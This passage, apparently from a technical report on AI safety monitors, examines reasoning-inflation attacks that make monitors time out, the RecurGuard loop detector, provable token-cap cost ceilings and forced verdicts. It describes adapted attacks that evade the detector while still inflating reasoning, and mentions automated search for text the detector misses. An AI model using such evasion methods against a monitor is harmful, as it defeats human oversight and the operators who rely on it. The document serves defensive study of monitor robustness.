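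Aziz and Kibria (2026) estimated in *RecurGuard* how large such a bill could be for a general reasoning model. On Claude Opus 4.7, a query with attack text cost about 40 cents, and an ordinary one cost about a quarter of a cent. Ten thousand attacked queries a day would cost roughly $4,000 instead of $23. The estimate is very rough because they ran only three attacked queries on this model.

An operator who can't charge the author can still set a quota for each source. If text from one website keeps causing timeouts, for example, the agent could stop reading that site for a day.

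### Stopping runaway reasoning early

Slow inputs would take up less of a monitor's capacity if a program could recognize them before the deadline. Aziz and Kibria's detector, RecurGuard, checks a model's reasoning as the model writes it and stops the model if the reasoning seems to be repeating itself.

RecurGuard divides the reasoning into chunks of 64 words and uses a small encoder to measure how similar two chunks are. It then computes three signals. One measures how often the latest chunk resembles recent ones. Another measures whether the reasoning is still covering new ground. The third compares the chunk with the user's question and with the earlier reasoning:

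progress = similarity to the question − highest similarity to any earlier chunk.

A strongly negative value means the model has drifted from the question and is repeating itself. RecurGuard stops the model only if all three signals look bad for three chunks in a row. This can't happen before the fifth chunk, or 320 words, so a check that ends after 300 tokens never triggers it.

Aziz and Kibria set the thresholds using only examples of ordinary reasoning, then tested RecurGuard on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. RecurGuard detected 99 of 100 inputs that used Kumar and colleagues' attack and 46 of 50 that used another published attack. It raised no false alarms on 150 ordinary questions, which puts the true false-alarm rate below about 2.5% with 95% confidence. The third signal alone performed as well on Kumar and colleagues' attack as all three together.

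Each detection saved about 92% of the tokens the model would otherwise have written. On this model, an attacked query averaged 8,155 tokens, so RecurGuard stopped it after about 650, which takes 13 seconds at 50 tokens per second. The ten-slot monitor could then process about 46 slow inputs a minute instead of 15.

Detection worked much less well when Aziz and Kibria adapted the attacks to avoid it. In the table, amplification is the average number of tokens the model wrote divided by the number it wrote for ordinary questions.

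| Attack | Amplification | Detected by RecurGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues' attack | 22.8 | 99% |
| Second published attack | 22.5 | 92% |
| First adapted attack | 11.9 | 21% |
| Second adapted attack | 2.2 | 0% |

The second adapted attack escaped detection every time but lost most of its effect. Aziz and Kibria argue that attackers face this tradeoff because reasoning that stays close enough to the question to avoid the alarm usually reaches an answer. But the first adapted attack kept about half of the original amplification, and RecurGuard missed it in nearly four-fifths of cases. With an amplification of 11.9, a 6-second check would take more than a minute and exceed the 40-second limit. Aziz and Kibria also didn't test attackers who use an automated search to find text that the detector misses, and such attackers might do better.

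Two plain length limits did much better on the first adapted attack, catching 94% and 99% of cases. Aziz and Kibria reject them as a complete defense because the limits also flagged 69% and 80% of ordinary answers to programming problems, which tend to be long. That objection is weaker for a safety monitor, which does the same kind of task repeatedly. On short factual questions, the same limits raised false alarms only about 1% of the time. If a monitor's ordinary reasoning is equally uniform, a length limit may detect slow inputs better than RecurGuard, although it takes longer to stop them.

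RecurGuard also needs access to the model's full reasoning. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows customers only a summary, RecurGuard detected 5 of 30 attacked queries. On Claude Opus 4.7, it couldn't run because the model returned no visible reasoning. A company that runs its own open-weight monitor doesn't have this problem, but one that rents a monitor from a provider may.

None of these tests used a safety monitor. A monitor's "question" consists of a policy and the text it has to judge. If an outsider wrote that text, staying close to it doesn't show that the monitor's reasoning is healthy. The operator would probably need to measure progress against the policy alone and set new thresholds.

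Even a correct alarm leaves the monitor without a verdict, so the operator still needs a fallback. But an alarm provides information about p. RecurGuard rarely raised one on ordinary reasoning, so an alarm suggests that someone may have tampered with the input, which is a good reason to block it. A timeout without an alarm is not evidence that the input is safe, because the first adapted attack often went undetected.

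## Can a reasoning monitor be given a provable cost ceiling?

A reasoning monitor can be given a provable ceiling on the computation it spends on any one input, including one an attacker chose, by limiting how much it reads and writes. With a little more engineering, the monitor will also return a verdict every time, but nobody can yet prove that the verdict will be right.

Bounded work, a verdict by the deadline, and a correct verdict by the deadline are separate guarantees. Bounded work means that no input can make the monitor exceed a known amount of computation. A verdict by the deadline means that the monitor always answers "allow" or "block" in time, so the system never has to fail open or fail closed. The third guarantee adds that the answer is right. A program that immediately blocks everything meets the first two but is useless as a monitor.

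### Proving the ceiling

Suppose a program counts the tokens in each input, including the policy, and rejects any input over N tokens before the model runs. While the model writes, the program counts its tokens too and stops it at K. According to the cost formula, processing one token with t others in view takes about 2P + 4tLd operations, whatever the text says. The model processes at most N + K tokens and never has more than N + K in view, so the total is at most

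(N + K) × (2P + 4(N + K)Ld).

Nothing in this argument depends on the content of the input, so the ceiling holds for all inputs.

For the 8-billion-parameter monitor, let N be 4,000 and K be 2,000. Each token then takes at most 19.1 billion operations, so all 6,000 take at most 115 trillion. This slightly overcounts, because early tokens have few others before them to attend to. Counting only the tokens each one attends to gives 96 trillion operations for the parameters and 9.4 trillion for attention, or about 105 trillion in all.

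An ordinary 4,000-token input, on which the monitor writes 300 tokens, takes 74 trillion operations. The cap therefore limits amplification to about 1.4 times the operations and 6.7 times the writing time (40 seconds instead of 6). The formula omits some minor operations, but a programmer could count them for a particular model in the same way.

A monitor without a token cap still has a ceiling if its context window, the longest text it can handle, is finite. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) describes generation as continuing until the model produces an end marker or fills that window. The limit this implies is usually too high to be helpful. With a window of 128,000 tokens, the example monitor could perform about 6,300 trillion operations on one input, 60 times as many as with the cap, and write for more than 40 minutes.

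### What the proof assumes

The ceiling covers one run of one model. If the program retries after a failure, the operator has to multiply the ceiling by the number of attempts. Ten retries, Claude Code's default for temporary failures, would raise it to about 1,160 trillion operations. If the monitor can call tools, such as a web search, the operator also has to count the tool's work and the text it returns, which the monitor has to read. The cap must include hidden reasoning tokens, and any cleaning step that runs before the model needs its own bound.

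A limit in seconds requires more. A crowded server might manage only 10 tokens per second for each request instead of 50, and then 2,000 tokens take 200 seconds. The operator can promise a time only by reserving enough hardware for every running check to keep a minimum speed and by limiting how many checks may wait. Suppose reading takes at most R seconds, the model writes at least r tokens per second, and at most q checks wait ahead of a new one for the same slot. The new check then ends within

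(q + 1)(R + K/r)

seconds. With one second for reading, 50 tokens per second and two checks ahead, that is 123 seconds. Inputs that arrive when the line is full have to go straight to the fallback.

### Would the model stop by itself?

An operator might hope to do without a cap because models normally finish. Under plain sampling, the program picks each token, including the marker that ends the answer, with exactly the probability the model gives it. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proves that any transformer (the standard design for language models) with a fixed number of layers, sampled this way, eventually stops with probability 1.

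The proof works because a transformer's internal values stay within fixed limits however long the text gets. The end marker's probability therefore never falls below some positive number ξ, so the chance that the model is still writing after t tokens is at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which shrinks toward zero. Without such a lower bound, a model may run forever. In an example that Du and colleagues built from an older type of network, the end marker's probability after t tokens is 1/(eᵗ + 1). This is always positive but falls so fast that the network has about a 30% chance of never stopping.

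A guarantee that the model will eventually stop is also weak. If the end marker has a probability of 0.1% at every step, the model is certain to stop, after an average of 1,000 tokens, but 13.5% of the time it will still be writing after 2,000.

Many programs don't use plain sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and other common methods choose only among the likeliest few, so the end marker may never be a candidate. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that a model certain to stop under plain sampling can run forever under these methods. They also found that when GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued Wikipedia passages with greedy decoding, 37.9% of its continuations hadn't ended after 500 tokens.

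They repaired this by changing the model so that the end marker's probability after t tokens is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, for a small number ε. For GPT-2 they set ε to 0.0025, so this minimum passes one half after about 277 tokens. The end marker is then the most likely token, so greedy decoding has to pick it. Every continuation ended in time, but the model got worse at predicting text, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 20.9 to 27.3. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model*, let the probability fall again as long as it stays above the rising minimum. This version predicted text better than the original repair and kept the guarantee. Both designs in effect build a cap into the model, which pushes it to stop whether or not it has finished.

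Newer reasoning models can still get caught in loops. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open models AIME problems and counted a response as looping if the same stretch of 30 units of text appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model whose outputs it had learned from. On the hardest problems, the smaller model looped in 51%. Sampling with more randomness removed most of the loops, although the smaller model's answers were still longer than the larger one's. An operator who wants a monitor to give the same verdict every time would turn the randomness down, which makes loops more likely.

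Some generators have a built-in limit on the number of steps per block of text. A diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks and fills in several at a time. The method in *CD4LM* (2026) fills at least one blank per step and never reopens a filled one, so a block of 32 blanks takes at most 32 steps. The operator still has to limit the number of blocks.

### Forcing a verdict at the cap

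A token cap may stop the model before it finishes reasoning. The program can still get an answer by inserting the marker that normally ends the reasoning, adding a phrase such as "Final Answer:", and letting the model continue. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) does this with a second call to the model. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) does it within a single run by making the end-of-reasoning marker the only token the model can pick once it reaches the limit.

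The model may still not answer when its reasoning is cut off. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model asked for its final answer sometimes kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens mid-sentence. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) found that models interrupted early often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could then be ten times as long as usual. If an operator caps the reasoning but not the answer, the only ceiling is therefore the context window, which is much higher.

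A monitor can avoid this because it has only two possible answers. After inserting the marker, the program compares the probabilities the model gives to "allow" and "block" as the next token and picks the more probable one, so it always produces an answer. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) calls this constrained readout and uses it to obtain bids from models in simulated auctions. If the operator reserves 20 of the 2,000 tokens for the marker, the closing phrase and the verdict, the ceiling stays at 105 trillion operations. With reserved capacity, the monitor is then guaranteed to return a verdict by the deadline, as long as the hardware keeps working.

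The operator could set the program to block dangerous actions unless "allow" has a probability of at least 99%, instead of taking whichever answer is likelier.

Telling the model to hurry is no substitute for a provable cost ceiling. In tests by Wu and colleagues, models usually wrote less when told to speed up, but on hard problems some stopped reasoning immediately and answered wrongly. This "panic" accounted for over 90% of the new errors.

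### Giving a provisional verdict first

An anytime algorithm has a usable answer ready whenever it is interrupted, and improves that answer if given more time. A route planner, for example, can keep the shortest route it has found so far, so the driver can leave at any moment. Wu and colleagues trace the idea to 1988 work by Dean and Boddy.

A monitor could similarly give a one-token verdict first, which the program would store, and then reason and replace the verdict if necessary. If the model reached its cap or the server crashed, the program would still have the stored verdict, whereas forcing the model to answer requires a working server.

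The route planner's answer never gets worse, because it can measure each new route and discard the longer one. A monitor can't compare its verdicts this way, so more reasoning may replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. More reasoning still seems to help on average. When Wu and colleagues stopped models at points between 10% and 90% of their full reasoning and forced an answer, accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning, though they tested only mathematics and programming problems.

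The safety monitor CoLaGuard shows the same pattern. It reasons in up to six latent steps, without writing words, and *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports its F1 score when it is stopped after each step. The score rose steadily from 80.9 with no steps to 83.8 with all six. Even with no steps, CoLaGuard scored 5.4 points higher than Llama Guard 3, a monitor that doesn't reason. Interrupting CoLaGuard at the worst moment therefore lowers its F1 score by less than 3 points on average.

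### How much accuracy a budget costs

The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the task. *ThinkBit* (2026) forced answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on 500 competition mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage that the model and a heavily compressed copy of it got right.

| Limit on reasoning tokens | Original model | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 41.4 |
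| 2,000 | 77.0 | 41.8 |
| 4,000 | 82.4 | 43.2 |
| 8,000 | 86.0 | 40.4 |
| 16,000 | 90.0 | 41.4 |
| 32,000, no forced answer | 90.2 | 27.8 |

At the tightest limit, the original model got at least 79 questions wrong that it answered correctly with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The compressed copy gained almost nothing from a longer limit. It did much worse when it wasn't forced to answer, apparently because it often failed to finish. Forcing an answer can therefore improve accuracy when the model would otherwise give none.

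Safety judgments seem to need much less reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues trained a separate version of their 8-billion-parameter monitor for each of several explanation lengths. The original explanations averaged 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens. A larger model rewrote them in one to ten sentences, and the one-sentence versions averaged about 15 tokens.

| Reasoning | F1, standard safety tests | F1, new policies | Extra time |
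|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 84.5 | n/a |
| One sentence | 84.1 | 85.4 | 34.9% |
| Full length | 84.1 | 87.8 | 170.7% |

With one sentence of reasoning, the monitor did as well on the standard tests as with fifteen, but it lost most of the benefit of reasoning on new policies. The whole loss came from the test set whose policies contradict the usual rules, where F1 fell from 88.2 to 83.7. The full-length monitor's scores on that set varied by about 2 points between runs, so the drop is probably real. Extra training on keeping conversations to permitted topics raised the one-sentence monitor's score on new policies to 87.6, almost as high as the full-length monitor scored without that training.

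The monitor had learned to keep to these budgets, but no program enforced them. The one-sentence monitor could still write pages about an unusual input, so it needs a token cap as well. Even the full-length explanations averaged only 300 tokens, so a cap of 2,000 would probably interrupt few ordinary checks. The tests don't show how accurate the verdicts would be on inputs chosen to reach the cap.

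A developer can also train a model for the token limit it will run under. *Budget Internalization* (2026) compares this with forcing answers and describes a tradeoff in which training for a fixed budget improves accuracy within that budget but reduces the gain from additional tokens. This suits a monitor with a hard cap, which never gets additional tokens. Another option is latent reasoning, which the model does not write out. The monitor in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* classified prompts about as well as its teacher model, which writes out its reasoning.

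### Problems that need long reasoning

An operator could guarantee a correct verdict by the deadline only by knowing that K tokens are always enough. Theorists have proved that for some problems, no fixed number of tokens is enough for inputs of every length.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that three such problems each require a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. The first is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros. The second is to find two numbers in a list that, added to the last number, give a multiple of a fixed number. The third is to decide whether a path connects two points in a network.

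The proof assumes that each time a model writes a token, it can carry forward only a fixed-size summary of earlier text and look up only a fixed number of earlier tokens. The proof uses a set of input beginnings large enough that two of them must produce the same summary. If the reasoning is too short, the model sees the same information at every step in both cases and gives the same answer. But some ending makes the correct answers differ, so the model must get one of them wrong.

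Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, simplified transformers differently, by assuming that each attention head looks at exactly one earlier token. They proved similar bounds for multiplying numbers, finding a median, finding a path, and deciding whether a string has an even number of ones. For any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize, including any regex without backreferences, such a transformer needs either no reasoning at all or a number of steps at least proportional to the text's length.

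Another approach treats the whole model as a circuit. Text passes through a fixed number of layers each time the model runs, so a model that runs a fixed number of times has a fixed depth, however long its input. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) showed that this limits the model's accuracy regardless of training. On some tasks, such as working out the combined effect of a long list of rearrangements of five objects, it can do no better than guess once the list is long enough. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that letting the number of runs grow logarithmically with input length adds only slightly to what a transformer can do, whereas polynomial growth lets it solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

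All of these results describe how the number of steps grows as inputs get longer, but a monitor that rejects inputs over 4,000 tokens only needs a limit for inputs up to that length. A bound "proportional to the input" doesn't establish whether 4,000 tokens require 40 steps or 40,000.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on problems with up to 101 items. For the matching and path problems, limits of 50 and 100 words reduced accuracy on the largest inputs, while 200 words were enough for nearly perfect answers. This suggests that the model needs roughly one to two words per item. At that rate, an input with 2,000 items would need 2,000 to 4,000 words, more than a 2,000-token cap would allow.

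### Do these limits apply to safety judgments?

No theorem covers a question like "Is this message harassment?", because nobody has defined the right answer mathematically. The theorems could apply to parts of some judgments. Suppose an agent's log records hundreds of file copies, and the monitor has to decide whether a secret file ended up in a public folder. This is the path problem, with files as points and copies as connections. Under Tomlinson and colleagues' assumptions, a fixed token cap will fail on long enough logs.

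Their model leaves out tools, however. An ordinary program can trace the copies in time proportional to the length of the log and give the monitor the result. The theorems don't cover judgments without this kind of structure, and the one-sentence results suggest that many of those judgments need very little reasoning.

Meeting a lower bound doesn't guarantee success either. When Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to count ones step by step in its answer, it often refused or skipped ahead to a wrong total, even though it had enough tokens to count correctly.

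### Statistical guarantees for stopping early

A monitor could save time by stopping once it seems sure. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that stops a model when its certainty about an answer passes a threshold. In the paper's experiments, forcing the model to continue helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. But a threshold alone provides no guarantee, since a model can be certain and wrong.

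An operator could measure how often stopping the monitor's reasoning early changes its verdict. Suppose the monitor judges 3,000 past inputs, and its early verdict always matches its verdict after full reasoning. If the two differed on 0.1% of inputs, the chance of seeing no difference in 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%.

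This calculation assumes that future inputs are drawn at random from the same pool as past ones. That may be nearly true for ordinary users, at least until their habits change, but not for an attacker. Even if early stopping changes the verdict on only one input in 10,000, an attacker who finds such an input can send it repeatedly, and the error rate on that attacker's traffic may be close to 100%. Some statistical methods assume only that the order of past and future inputs doesn't affect their probability, but inputs chosen to cause errors violate that assumption too.

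The test also compares the early verdict with the full one, so it can't detect mistakes that both share. It is most useful where outsiders have little influence over the input, such as in a company's own scheduled jobs.

### Why linear-time regex matching keeps its answers

A lockstep regex engine is both fast and correct for the patterns it supports. Whether a text matches a pattern is a mathematical question with one answer, and lockstep and backtracking engines both compute it. The lockstep engine saves time by merging paths that have reached the same state, which can't affect the result.

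A token cap saves time by stopping the model's reasoning early, but further reasoning might have changed the verdict. The step limit in PCRE similarly produced wrong answers when it ended the search too soon. ModSecurity reports an error when a regex reaches its limit, but an "allow" verdict forced by a token cap looks like any other "allow" unless the program records that the cap ended the reasoning.

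To match the lockstep engine's guarantee, someone would have to prove that, for every permitted input, the verdict after K tokens is the same as the verdict after unlimited reasoning. Free text allows far too many inputs to check, and no known theory of language models makes checking them unnecessary. If the input is limited to a small set of fixed fields, an operator can check every possibility. The refund monitor with 600 possible inputs can look up verdicts that a person has already reviewed, so its verdict will be correct and on time provided the reviewer made no mistakes.
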